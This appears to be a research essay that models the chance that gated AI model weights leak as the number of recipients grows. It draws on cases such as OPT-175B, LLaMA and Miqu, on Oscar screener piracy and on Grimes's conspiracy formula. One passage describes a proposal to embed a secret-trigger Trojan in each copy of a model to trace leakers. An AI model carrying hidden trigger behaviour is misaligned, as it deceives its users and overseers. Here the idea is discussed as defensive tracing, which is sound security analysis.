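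## Does a leak become certain as recipients multiply?

Giving a model's weights to more people increases the number who could post them. Whether a leak eventually becomes certain depends on who the recipients are, how they affect each other and how long the weights stay worth leaking. OPT-175B probably stayed private for months after July 2022, even though 668 entities could download it by then.

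### Who makes the argument

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* makes a milder claim. When a developer shares weights with a select group, such as researchers at institutions, the risk of a leak "can increase as more people gain access", and it becomes harder to work out who was responsible.

MIRI (2024) argued that wider deployment makes a leak more likely because more people have lawful access to a file they could share, and intruders have more places to steal it from. It added that a developer can protect each copy better when there are only a few. Its main example was a model that runs on consumer devices, which would have far more holders than any gated research release.

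Neither source claims that a leak becomes certain. But if a leak were nearly certain above some number of recipients, a government could reasonably treat weights shared that widely as public. In its 2024 request for public comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA asked whether to define "wide availability" by the level of distribution, and gave 10,000 entities, 1 million entities and open publication as examples.

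Castro (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes restrictions on open models, said NTIA should ask whether people can find the weights and freely download them, rather than count downloads. He would treat a gated model as widely available if the developer approved every request automatically, but apparently not if the developer reviewed applicants and turned some away.

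Hugging Face (2024) wanted NTIA to consider the breadth of access as well as its scale, and argued that the group of researchers given access can be varied without being large. Meta (2024) referred NTIA to guidance from the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society group, which classifies releases by type of model and type of access. None of the three proposed a number, and MIRI was answering a different question.

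These are a small sample of the 332 comments NTIA received, according to its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*. NTIA's final report defines widely available weights as "open to the public" for download, without specifying how many people must have access.

Castro's rule has an advantage over counting recipients. A gate with automatic approval may have only 50 recipients so far, but it wouldn't stop the next person from downloading the weights and posting them. A gate with 10,000 carefully chosen recipients at least turns some people away. The rule doesn't settle how likely one of those 10,000 is to leak the weights, though.

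### The arithmetic

Suppose that each recipient has the same chance *p* of making the weights public, and that what one recipient does has no effect on the others. One recipient keeps the file private with probability 1 − *p*. Two recipients both keep it private with probability (1 − *p*)², and all *n* of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability of at least one leak is therefore:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

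| Chance per recipient | 100 recipients | 1,000 recipients | 10,000 recipients | 1 million recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 99.995% |

If each recipient has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights, a leak is unlikely with 100 recipients and almost certain with 10,000. The same values recur in the table because, when *p* is small, the result depends almost entirely on *n* times *p*. NTIA's example thresholds of 10,000 and 1 million entities both give a 99.995% chance of a leak, the first if *p* is 0.1% and the second if *p* is 0.001%. Choosing between them therefore amounts to guessing *p* to within a factor of 100.

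This formula leaves out time. Let λ be the leak rate, meaning the chance per day that a given recipient makes the weights public. If the rate is constant, one recipient keeps the file private for *t* days with probability e^(−λt), and all *n* recipients do so with probability e^(−λnt). The chance of a leak by day *t* is:

*P* = 1 − e^(−λnt)

The product *nt* is the number of recipient-days. In this model, 1,000 recipients who hold the weights for 10 days are as risky as 100 who hold them for 100 days. Setting *P* to one half gives the median time to a leak, ln 2/(λn). At a leak rate of one in 100,000 recipient-days, the median is 693 days for 100 recipients, 69 days for 1,000 and 7 days for 10,000. David Grimes used a similar formula to model how long conspiracies stay secret.

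Neither formula includes the chance that the developer itself loses the weights, which exists even with no recipients. Meta told NTIA that there is "always a risk" of closed weights ending up in public through security lapses, leaks or attacks that reconstruct a model from its outputs. If the developer has a 5% chance of losing the weights, adding ten recipients who each have a 0.1% chance of leaking them raises the total risk to about 6%, and adding 1,000 raises it to about 65%.

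A developer can reduce its own share of the risk by limiting the speed of a data centre's outgoing connections, so that copying the weights takes long enough for somebody to notice. This measure, listed in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, does not protect the copies that recipients have already downloaded.

### Do the individual chances add up?

Real recipients do not all have the same chance *p* of leaking. If they act independently, a leak becomes certain in the limit only if their chances add up to infinity or one recipient is certain to leak. If the sum is finite, the chance of a leak is at most that sum.

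Suppose the first recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the second a quarter of that, the third a ninth, and so on, so that recipient *i* has a chance of 0.01/*i*². Over infinitely many recipients, these chances add up to about 1.64%, so the chance of a leak would stay below 2% no matter how many the developer approved.

If the chances fall more slowly, as 0.01/*i*, their sum grows without limit, so a leak is certain with infinitely many recipients. But if the developer approved all eight billion people on Earth, the chance of a leak would still be only about 21%. The result for infinitely many recipients is therefore little help in estimating the risk from the next thousand.

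But the chance that each new recipient leaks the weights would keep falling only if each were more trustworthy than the last. Developers have good reason to approve the safest applicants first, which leaves riskier ones for when they expand access. Meta, for example, gave priority to published researchers when it reviewed requests for OPT-175B.

Reviewing applications also gets more expensive as their number grows. Meta received almost 700 requests a day for LLaMA, averaged over nearly five months. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about 14 full-time staff. A developer that doesn't want to pay for this can reject more people, make them wait or check them less carefully. Stability AI eventually accepted every applicant for SDXL 0.9, but only after the model had leaked.

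Extrapolating from the first recipients can greatly underestimate the risk if later recipients are less reliable. Suppose that the first 100 each have a 0.01% chance of leaking the weights, and the next 900, whom the developer screened less carefully, each have a 0.2% chance. The first group has about a 1% chance of a leak. Someone who assumed that the other 900 were equally reliable would predict a 9.5% chance for all 1,000, but the actual chance is 84%.

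Developers usually screen recipients only once. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* treats this as a convenience of usage agreements, but acknowledges that these agreements often do little to prevent unauthorised distribution. A recipient may later change jobs, fall out with the developer or forget which shared drive the file is on, so the risk they pose on day 300 may be quite different from the risk the developer assessed on day 0.

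### Holders who are not on the list

The number of approved recipients can also understate how many people hold the file. Hugging Face pointed out to NTIA that people can pass weights to each other individually. Someone who gets a copy this way has not applied to the developer or accepted its licence.

A few people who get the weights from approved recipients could be more likely to cause a leak than all the approved recipients together. Suppose that 1,000 approved recipients each have a 0.1% chance of posting the weights, and that 50 of them each give a copy to a different colleague. If each colleague has a 2% chance of posting it, there is a 64% chance that at least one colleague does, compared with a 63% chance that at least one approved recipient does.

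Shared workplaces can also lower the chance of a leak, because recipients in the same laboratory do not act independently. They may use one copy on one server, under a supervisor who tells everyone not to share it. If 1,000 people worked in 50 laboratories and each laboratory behaved like a single recipient with a 0.1% chance of leaking, the overall chance of a leak would be 5% instead of 63%. The chance for real laboratories should fall between these figures, since anyone who can open the file can ignore the supervisor.

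### Models that nobody wants

Whether recipients leak a model also depends on demand for it. If nobody without access wants the model, a thousand recipients may all lack a reason to post it, and adding another thousand changes little.

Suppose that a share *q* of gated models is wanted by no one, and that these never leak. For all the others, the simple formula holds. The chance that a model picked at random leaks is then:

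*P* = (1 − *q*) × [1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ]

As the number of recipients *n* grows, the chance of a leak approaches 1 − *q*, not 1. If 40% of models are unwanted and *p* is 0.1% for the rest, the chance is 38% with 1,000 recipients and 60% with 10,000, and it never exceeds 60%.

The 60% is an average over models that will almost certainly leak and unwanted models that won't leak at all. If a model has stayed contained with 1,000 recipients, the chance that it is unwanted rises from 40% to 64%. With 10,000 recipients, it rises to more than 99.9%. Long containment with many recipients may therefore show that a model is unwanted rather than that the developer's screening works.

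This may help explain OPT-175B. Thousands of applicants wanted it, but few of those left without access could have run it.

NTIA's final report quotes GitHub's argument that even for material posted openly on the internet, "the default state is obscurity", and that wide availability depends on people discovering and sharing it. Some models that appear unwanted and contained may therefore have leaked already.

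Developers could also make weights less attractive on purpose. MIRI mentioned research on models that would run only on particular hardware, so that a leaked copy would be useless to anyone without it. But every legitimate recipient would need that hardware too, which would rule out many of the academics to whom developers have given access.

Lack of demand also offers little protection against accidents such as a forgotten privacy setting.

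### Does tracing deter leakers?

A recipient who expects to be caught may decide not to leak. If every recipient has an identical file, each new recipient makes a leaker harder to identify. Each person's chance of leaking may therefore rise with the size of the group, and the simple formula would then understate how quickly the risk grows.

Papadimitriou and Garcia-Molina (2009), in *A Model for Data Leakage Detection*, studied the general problem of sensitive data leaking after someone gives it to a group of supposedly trusted parties. For weights, one solution would be to make different tiny changes to the numbers in each copy, which could identify the source of a leak even among 10,000 recipients.

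Such marks have weaknesses. Two recipients could compare their files to see where they differ. Quantising a file rounds its numbers, which might erase small changes. Mistral said the leaked copy of Miqu was both quantised and watermarked, but the company may have added the watermark after quantising the model.

There is little evidence on whether tracing deters anyone. Two leaked files apparently contained something that could identify their source, but neither case is a good test:

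- The LLaMA leaker seems to have left a personal download link in the torrent by mistake. Someone who had thought about being traced would have deleted it.
- The employee who leaked Miqu may not have known about the watermark. If they did know, it failed to deter them.

Any successes would be invisible, since a recipient who considers posting the weights and decides against it leaves no record.

Being identified must also have consequences if it is to deter leakers. NTIA noted that licences restricting use and redistribution can be hard to enforce. Neither Meta nor Mistral announced any punishment for the leakers.

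Even effective deterrence would only slow the growth in risk. If tracing reduced each recipient's chance of leaking the weights from 0.1% to 0.01%, the chance of a leak among 1,000 recipients would fall from 63% to 9.5%. With 10,000 recipients, it would return to 63%. Tracing also would not deter a thief who breaks into a recipient's computer, because the mark would identify the recipient.

### When the exposure ends first

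In the formula that includes time, the chance of a leak approaches certainty if the developer waits long enough, but gated releases usually end. With 100 recipients and a rate of one leak per 100,000 recipient-days, the median time to a leak is almost two years. If the developer publishes the weights after 180 days, the chance that they leak first is only 16%. With 1,000 recipients, that chance is 83%.

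An official release ends the risk, since there is nothing left to leak. It's less clear what happens when an equally good or better model becomes available elsewhere. Hugging Face told NTIA that an open alternative had followed every recent prominent closed model. For example, OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an interface in 2021, and BLOOM and OPT appeared with downloadable weights in 2022. MIRI estimated a delay of about two years by comparing the dates of GPT-3.5 (March 2022) and Mixtral 8x7B (December 2023), but acknowledged that the comparison was naive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has since put the gap at less than a year.

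Recipients have less reason to post the old file after a rival appears, though they still have it. If the leak rate starts at one leak per 100,000 recipient-days and halves every 180 days, the chance of a leak with 100 recipients never exceeds 23%, however long the developer waits. With 1,000 recipients, it approaches 93%. Under this assumption, the chance of a leak still approaches 100% as recipients multiply, but not as time passes.

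A halving every 180 days is only an illustration. By Mistral's account, Miqu was already an old model when it leaked, but people still wanted it because outsiders had nothing as good. Demand for a gated model probably depends on the best model outsiders can already get, and the gated model's age is a poor guide to that.

### Rough leak rates

Dividing leaks by recipient-days gives an estimate of the leak rate. The estimates below cover the few cases with any recipient count. All are rough, and a question mark follows the most doubtful inputs.

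| Case | Leaks | Recipient-days | Estimated leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 1 | 7,000 (?) | One in 7,000 |
| OPT-175B, if contained until 21 February 2023 | None by then | At least 140,000 | At most one in 140,000 |
| OPT-175B, if the October 2022 copy was public | 1 (?) | 46,000 (?) | One in 46,000 |
| GPT-2 (full) | None known | At most 1,056 | Too little data |
| Miqu, if Mistral had five customers | 1 | At most 615 | At least one in 615 |

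The Stable Diffusion figure assumes that 1,000 researchers each held the weights for seven days. If Stability AI was still approving people during that week, there were fewer recipient-days and the leak rate was higher. If the weights stayed contained for almost 12 days, the rate could be as low as one leak per 12,000 recipient-days.

A single leak is also weak evidence for any particular rate. This one is reasonably compatible with any rate between one leak per 1,900 recipient-days and one per 280,000. The weights would have had only a 2.5% chance of lasting 7,000 recipient-days at the higher rate, and the same chance of leaking that early at the lower one.

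For OPT-175B, the calculation starts on 26 July 2022, when Meta had approved 668 entities. It ends 210 days later, on 21 February 2023, around the release of FlexGen, which helps date the first clearly labelled copy. Multiplying 668 entities by 210 days gives about 140,000 entity-days. Ending the count on 1 February, the earliest likely upload date, would give about 127,000.

These totals leave out everyone who had access before 26 July and everyone Meta approved afterwards. If approvals grew steadily from zero over the first 84 days, those days would add about 28,000 recipient-days. The omissions make the leak rate look higher than it was, so one in 140,000 is an upper estimate if the weights did stay contained.

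The weights may have leaked earlier than the main estimate assumes. If the disputed repository of 3 October 2022 held downloadable weights, only 69 days had passed since Meta's count, which gives 46,000 recipient-days, or 74,000 with the earlier period included. The leak rate would then be two or three times as high as in the main estimate, and higher still if the copy had already been public for some time.

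GPT-2 provides almost no information about the leak rate. Even at Stable Diffusion's rate, four organisations holding the weights for the full 264 days from GPT-2's announcement (1,056 recipient-days) would have had an 86% chance of no leak. That count overstates the exposure, because OpenAI's partners had access for at most 188 days (752 recipient-days) and may never have received the weights.

The Miqu figure depends on an invented number of customers and counts companies rather than people. Counting 20 employees at each company lowers it to at least one in 12,300, and counting three people at each OPT-175B entity lowers that model's main estimate to at most one in 420,000. The gap between the two models remains large.

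### Can one value of *p* fit every case?

If we ignore time, a single value of *p*, the chance that any one recipient leaks the weights, fits several cases well. With *p* at 0.1%, the chance of a leak is 63% for Stable Diffusion's 1,000 recipients, 49% for OPT-175B's 668 and 0.4% for GPT-2's four. Given those odds, one leak, one long containment and one case without a known leak would not be unusual.

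A fixed 0.1% chance of a leak per recipient doesn't explain Miqu well, because five customers would have had only a 0.5% chance of leaking it. It also ignores how long recipients hold the weights. If each Stable Diffusion recipient had a 0.1% chance of leaking over one week, recipients with the same weekly chance would have kept OPT-175B private for 30 weeks only about once in 500 million tries. At OPT-175B's estimated rate, Stable Diffusion would have had only a 5% chance of leaking within its first week. An intermediate rate of one leak per 40,000 recipient-days gives Stable Diffusion a 16% chance of leaking that early and OPT-175B a 3% chance of staying private for 30 weeks.

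Those odds assume particular leak rates, and nobody knows the true one. The 1/(1 + *r*) formula from the comparison of OPT-175B with LLaMA works without knowing the rate, and *r* can be a ratio of recipient-days instead of days. OPT-175B lasted at least 20 times as many recipient-days as Stable Diffusion, which would happen one time in 21 if both had the same leak rate. This suggests that their rates differed, but luck could easily explain the gap.

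LLaMA makes luck a less convincing explanation. It leaked after a week, so Meta would have needed about 20,000 recipients by then to reach 140,000 recipient-days, which is hard to believe because it was reviewing applications case by case. If it had nearer 1,000, LLaMA leaked after about 7,000 recipient-days, roughly the same as Stable Diffusion. The chance that OPT-175B would outlast both by a factor of *r* is 2/((1 + *r*)(2 + *r*)), or one in 231 when *r* is 20. Adding Miqu with five customers lowers the chance to about one in 1,800.

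These odds are exaggerated, because they rely on guesses about LLaMA and Miqu and on cases that people noticed partly because they were striking. If the October 2022 copy of OPT-175B was public, the last figure shrinks to about one in 100. Still, the most natural reading is that leak rates differ between models, as we would expect if recipients respond to demand, screening and the risk of being caught.

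This makes past leaks a poor basis for predicting the next one. Giving weights to 1,000 recipients for 90 days adds up to 90,000 recipient-days. A leak in that time is practically certain at Stable Diffusion's rate, but the chance is 47% at the highest rate estimated for OPT-175B in the main calculation.

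## Evidence from film screeners and other widely shared secrets

Too few gated models have leaked to show how the risk grows with the number of recipients. Film screeners provide a longer record. Every year, studios send these advance copies of new films to people who vote on awards such as the Oscars, and for about two decades Andy Baio tracked which films leaked. Secrets that large groups kept for years also provide evidence, and David Grimes used three of them to estimate how often people give a secret away.

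### How Baio counted

Baio began looking for leaked screeners in 2004, when the MPAA, the studios' trade association, traced a leaked copy of *Something's Gotta Give* to a screener. The MPAA claimed this was the first such leak, according to Techdirt's *Analysis Of Pirated Oscar Movies Shows They're Almost All Available… In HD* (2015). Baio searched for downloadable screeners of 22 films that forecasters expected to be nominated. According to his post, as quoted in Blogcritics' *Leaky Screeners*, he found 21, ten of which had been online for over a month. He took the dates from text files that the pirate groups attached to their releases.

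He repeated the search every year. By 2012, his spreadsheet covered 310 films going back to 2003 (Silicon Florist, 2012), and it later reached 20 years of data (Boing Boing, 2022). For each film, he recorded when it leaked and whether the copy came from a screener, a retail disc or a camcorder in a cinema.

Unlike a list of known model leaks, Baio's list covers nominated films whether or not they leaked, so it also counts the cases where the studios' security worked. Nobody has compiled a comparable list of gated models.

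### The share that leaked

The table's figures for 2004 and 2015 come from Techdirt. Those for 2010 come from /Film's *Fewer Oscar Screeners Leaked Online This Year Than EVER Before*, and those for 2011 come from *Pirating the 2011 Oscars*. The later figures come from TorrentFreak's *Oscars Screener Leaks Drop to All-Time Low* and *Pirated Oscar Screeners Have Become a Rare Breed*.

| Awards year | Nominated films with a leaked screener | Nominated films with other leaks |
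|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 89% | |
| 2010 | 14 of 34 (41%) | |
| 2011 | 38% | 66% in high quality, including screeners |
| 2015 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 34 of 36 in some form, including screeners |
| 2019 | 7 (under 25%) | About 90% in high quality |
| 2021 | 3 (under 10%) | 100% in high quality |
| 2022 | 3 | 88% in high quality |

The decline was uneven. TechCentral reported that half of the nominated films leaked from screeners in 2016. The counts for 2010 and 2011 date from the day of the nominations, so they exclude any screeners that leaked between then and the ceremony.

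These percentages are shares of nominated films, not of screeners sent. In 2010, voters received screeners of only 30 of the 34 nominated films, and 47% of those leaked. In 2015, one voter received 68 screeners, many of them for films that were not nominated. The 12 known leaks are 18% of that total, but this is a minimum because Baio did not count leaks of films that were not nominated.

### How quickly they leaked

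Most of Baio's times start when a film opened in cinemas. The median was 21 days in 2010, up from 11 the year before. TorrentFreak's *95% Of Oscar Contenders Leaked on Pirate Sites Already* gives an average of 25 days to the first leak in 2015. These figures don't measure how long screeners stayed contained, because a studio may send them out weeks after the film opens, and someone with a camcorder can leak a film without a screener.

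The Los Angeles Times' *Great research on movie piracy* (2008) gives the closest figure to a containment time. That year, DVD-quality pirated copies appeared less than a week after the studio sent the disc to shops or mailed it to voters. Screeners alone may have taken longer to leak, since anyone could buy and copy a shop disc. The only nominated films without a high-quality pirated copy were those that had not been released on disc to either voters or the public.

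### Why leaks from screeners became rare

In 2012, Baio wrote that the MPAA "seems to be winning the battle to stop screener leaks", but according to Boing Boing (2012) he concluded that the studios had "lost the war". That year, 92% of the nominated films were available as high-quality copies of commercial discs.

Watermarks probably contributed to the decline. *Pirating the 2011 Oscars* attributes part of it to them and to prosecutions. In 2008, though, the Los Angeles Times attributed that year's drop to studios apparently sending fewer screeners. That doesn't explain 2010, when studios sent voters nearly every nominated film.

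Chance events within a small group of pirates also affected how many screeners leaked. One group, Hive-CM8, released most of the leaked screeners in 2018, according to TorrentFreak's *All Oscar Contenders Leaked on Pirate Sites, Again*. Before the 2019 awards, it lost its website and email, and with them its contacts, and the number of leaks fell from 12 to seven. Another group said that the protection on its disc had been harder to break that year. Screener leaks were therefore not independent, and a year's total could depend on one group's access.

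The better explanation for the period from about 2015 is that pirates no longer needed screeners, because studios still mailed most of them as standard-definition DVDs while high-definition copies were available from other sources. More than half of the films nominated in 2022 premiered on a streaming service, and pirated copies of such films usually appear the same day.

When a better copy of a film is already online, an awards voter's screener stays contained, but this is no evidence that the voter would have kept it private. In statistical terms, the observation is censored. Screeners still leaked when there was no better copy. A screener of *The Power of the Dog* appeared online in September 2021, before the film came out on 1 December. TorrentFreak's information from the leaker suggested that it came from a film festival rather than an awards voter.

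Streams have since replaced many of the discs. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, offers studios forensic watermarking in its online screening room. More than 11,000 members have access, according to mxdwn. Leaks have continued, as TorrentFreak reported in *Pirates Surprise as Oscar-Nominated Movie Screeners Leak Online Again* (2025).

### Marking weights like screeners

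After LLaMA leaked, a newsletter by the Center for AI Safety suggested that AI developers borrow from the film industry. They could encrypt the weights, or put an undetectable Trojan in each copy to identify it. A Trojan is a behaviour that appears only when someone enters a secret input, so a developer could test a leaked model to learn whose copy it was.

The film record supports the claim that watermarks identify leakers. In 2004, a watermark led the authorities to Carmine Caridi, an Academy member who had lent out his screeners, according to the Los Angeles Times (2005). His case also shows that a watermark identifies the approved recipient, who may not be the person who put the file online.

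There is much less evidence that marks prevent leaks. The best test would compare marked and unmarked screeners from the same year, and the 2015 season nearly allowed this. Tribbey's *Awards Screeners on Disc ‘Alive and Well’* cites Bryan Ellenburg, a content security consultant, who said that 17 of 48 notable titles had gone out by ordinary post, which he took as a sign that they had no watermark. At least a quarter of the roughly 50 titles he tracked leaked before their commercial disc release. But Tribbey does not report how many of the leaked titles were marked, so the leak rates of marked and unmarked screeners can't be compared.

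By a rough calculation, watermarks made voters at best about five times less likely to leak a film, if they caused the whole improvement between 2004 and 2015. Suppose each film goes to 5,000 voters who act independently. If 89% of films leak, as in 2004, each voter has about a one in 2,300 chance of leaking a given film. If 33% leak, as in 2015, the chance is about one in 12,000. A developer whose recipients were as careful as the 2015 voters would face an 8% chance of a leak with 1,000 recipients and 56% with 10,000.

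This overstates the effect of watermarks, because better copies and fewer active pirates explain some of the decline. Watermarking weights is therefore worth trying for a release to a few hundred people, but it can't be relied on to contain a model that thousands hold.

Studios also struggled to apply their measures consistently. In 2005, some did not watermark films already out on DVD. The Academy stopped requiring a form that spelled out the penalties for sharing because voters disliked it so much. Cost was another obstacle. Ellenburg estimated that a marked disc cost well over $20 to make and ship, compared with less than $2 for an unmarked one.

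### Grimes's three secrets

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that a faked Moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer would have come out long ago. He gave the probability that a secret has come out after *t* years as:

*L* = 1 − e^(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*))

Here *N* is the number of people who know the secret, and *p* is the chance that any one of them gives it away in a year. Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that had come out, assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did.

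| Secret | People | Years until exposure | Chance per person per year (*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00000409, or one in 244,000 |
| The Tuskegee study, which denied penicillin to men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00000420, or one in 238,000 |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.000245, or one in 4,100 |

Grimes deliberately chose large values of *N*, which make *p* smaller. For PRISM, he counted the agency's entire staff of 30,000, most of whom probably knew nothing about the program. For the FBI, he counted all 500 forensic staff, although only 28 agents did the discredited hair analysis. Using 28 instead would raise *p* to about one in 230. The estimates of *p* are therefore lower bounds and depend heavily on who counts as knowing the secret.

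### The 63% ceiling

The formula contains a mistake that matters for large groups. Grimes uses 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* as the expected number of leaks per year, but it is the probability that at least one person leaks in a year. It therefore can't exceed 1, even though several people can leak in the same year. As a result, the formula never puts the chance of exposure within the first year above 1 − e^(−1), or 63%, even if everyone on Earth knows the secret.

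For a week, the same ceiling is 1.9%. LLaMA leaked after about a week, which would have been a fluke under this formula no matter how many people Meta had approved. If time were measured in days, with *p* as a daily chance, the ceiling would rise to 63% per day, but the choice of unit can't change the real risk. The formula for independent recipients avoids this problem by multiplying the leak rate by the number of people.

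The ceiling also explains why none of the conspiracies Grimes imagined took less than three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. He gives 3.17 years for a suppressed cancer cure known to 714,000 people. With the same *p* and a rate that grows in proportion to the group, it would take about one year. Correcting the mistake therefore strengthens his conclusion that very large conspiracies fail quickly, though it makes little difference for small groups.

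Grimes's 2016 *Correction* fixed a different mistake. When the number of conspirators changed over time, the original formula treated the current risk as if it had applied in every earlier year. In one example, the chance that a secret had ever come out rose to 38% after 29 years and then fell as the conspirators died, which is impossible. The corrected formula adds up the risk from each moment, so the total can only rise. The ceiling remains, and Grimes kept the same expression in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*.

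### Secrets that never came out

Critics attacked both the mathematics and the choice of cases. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* agreed with a writer named Robbins that a basic early error undermined the whole model, but it still accepted that secrets are more likely to come out when more people know them and more time passes. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail*, Kurtis Hagen objected to the broader claim because it is difficult to know how many conspiracies succeed.

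Hagen's objection matters more for model weights. Estimating *p* only from exposed secrets overstates how often secrets come out, just as leaving out censored cases makes containment look shorter than it is.

Grimes acknowledged that this bias might exist but thought his cautious choices elsewhere outweighed it. They may, but nobody can check without knowing about the secrets that were never exposed. Baio's list does not have this problem, so it is better evidence.

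### From films and secrets to weights

Film screeners resemble gated weights in that many people hold a copy, any one of them can make it public, and the distributor can mark each copy. A screener also loses its value when something better comes out, as GPT-2's weights became less valuable once others had published similar models. By contrast, secrets about wrongdoing may still cause a scandal decades later, as the Tuskegee study did.

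Grimes's estimates of *p* are too low to use for weights. Stable Diffusion leaked after roughly 7,000 recipient-days, a rate of one leak per 19 recipient-years, which is about 200 times the highest of his three rates. One leak is weak evidence, and Grimes meant his rates to be low, but the motives also differ. The people who exposed his three secrets accused their own institutions of serious wrongdoing. Someone who posts weights may just want to share something useful, and most of the other recipients have no wrongdoing to hide.

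Films are easier to use than large models. Anyone can watch a leaked screener, and Tribbey reports that people downloaded one *Hobbit* film more than 500,000 times within 24 hours. Few of those people could have run OPT-175B. A DVD is also far smaller than most of the gated language models, though the size difference probably matters less.

Pirate groups look for screeners every winter and compete to release them first. No group is known to collect gated weights this way, so an approved recipient is less likely to meet someone who wants the file and knows how to distribute it. On the other hand, film leakers risk public penalties. BBC's *How the Oscars became high season for film piracy* describes Warner Bros' lawsuit against a talent agency over leaked screeners and a California man's sentence of eight months' house arrest for film piracy. No penalties are known for the people who leaked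 LLaMA and Miqu.

Screeners moved from discs to streams, and AI developers can similarly offer a model through an interface instead of sending the weights. The interface protects a model better than streaming protects a film, because a voter who records a stream has the whole film, while a researcher who saves a model's answers does not have its weights.
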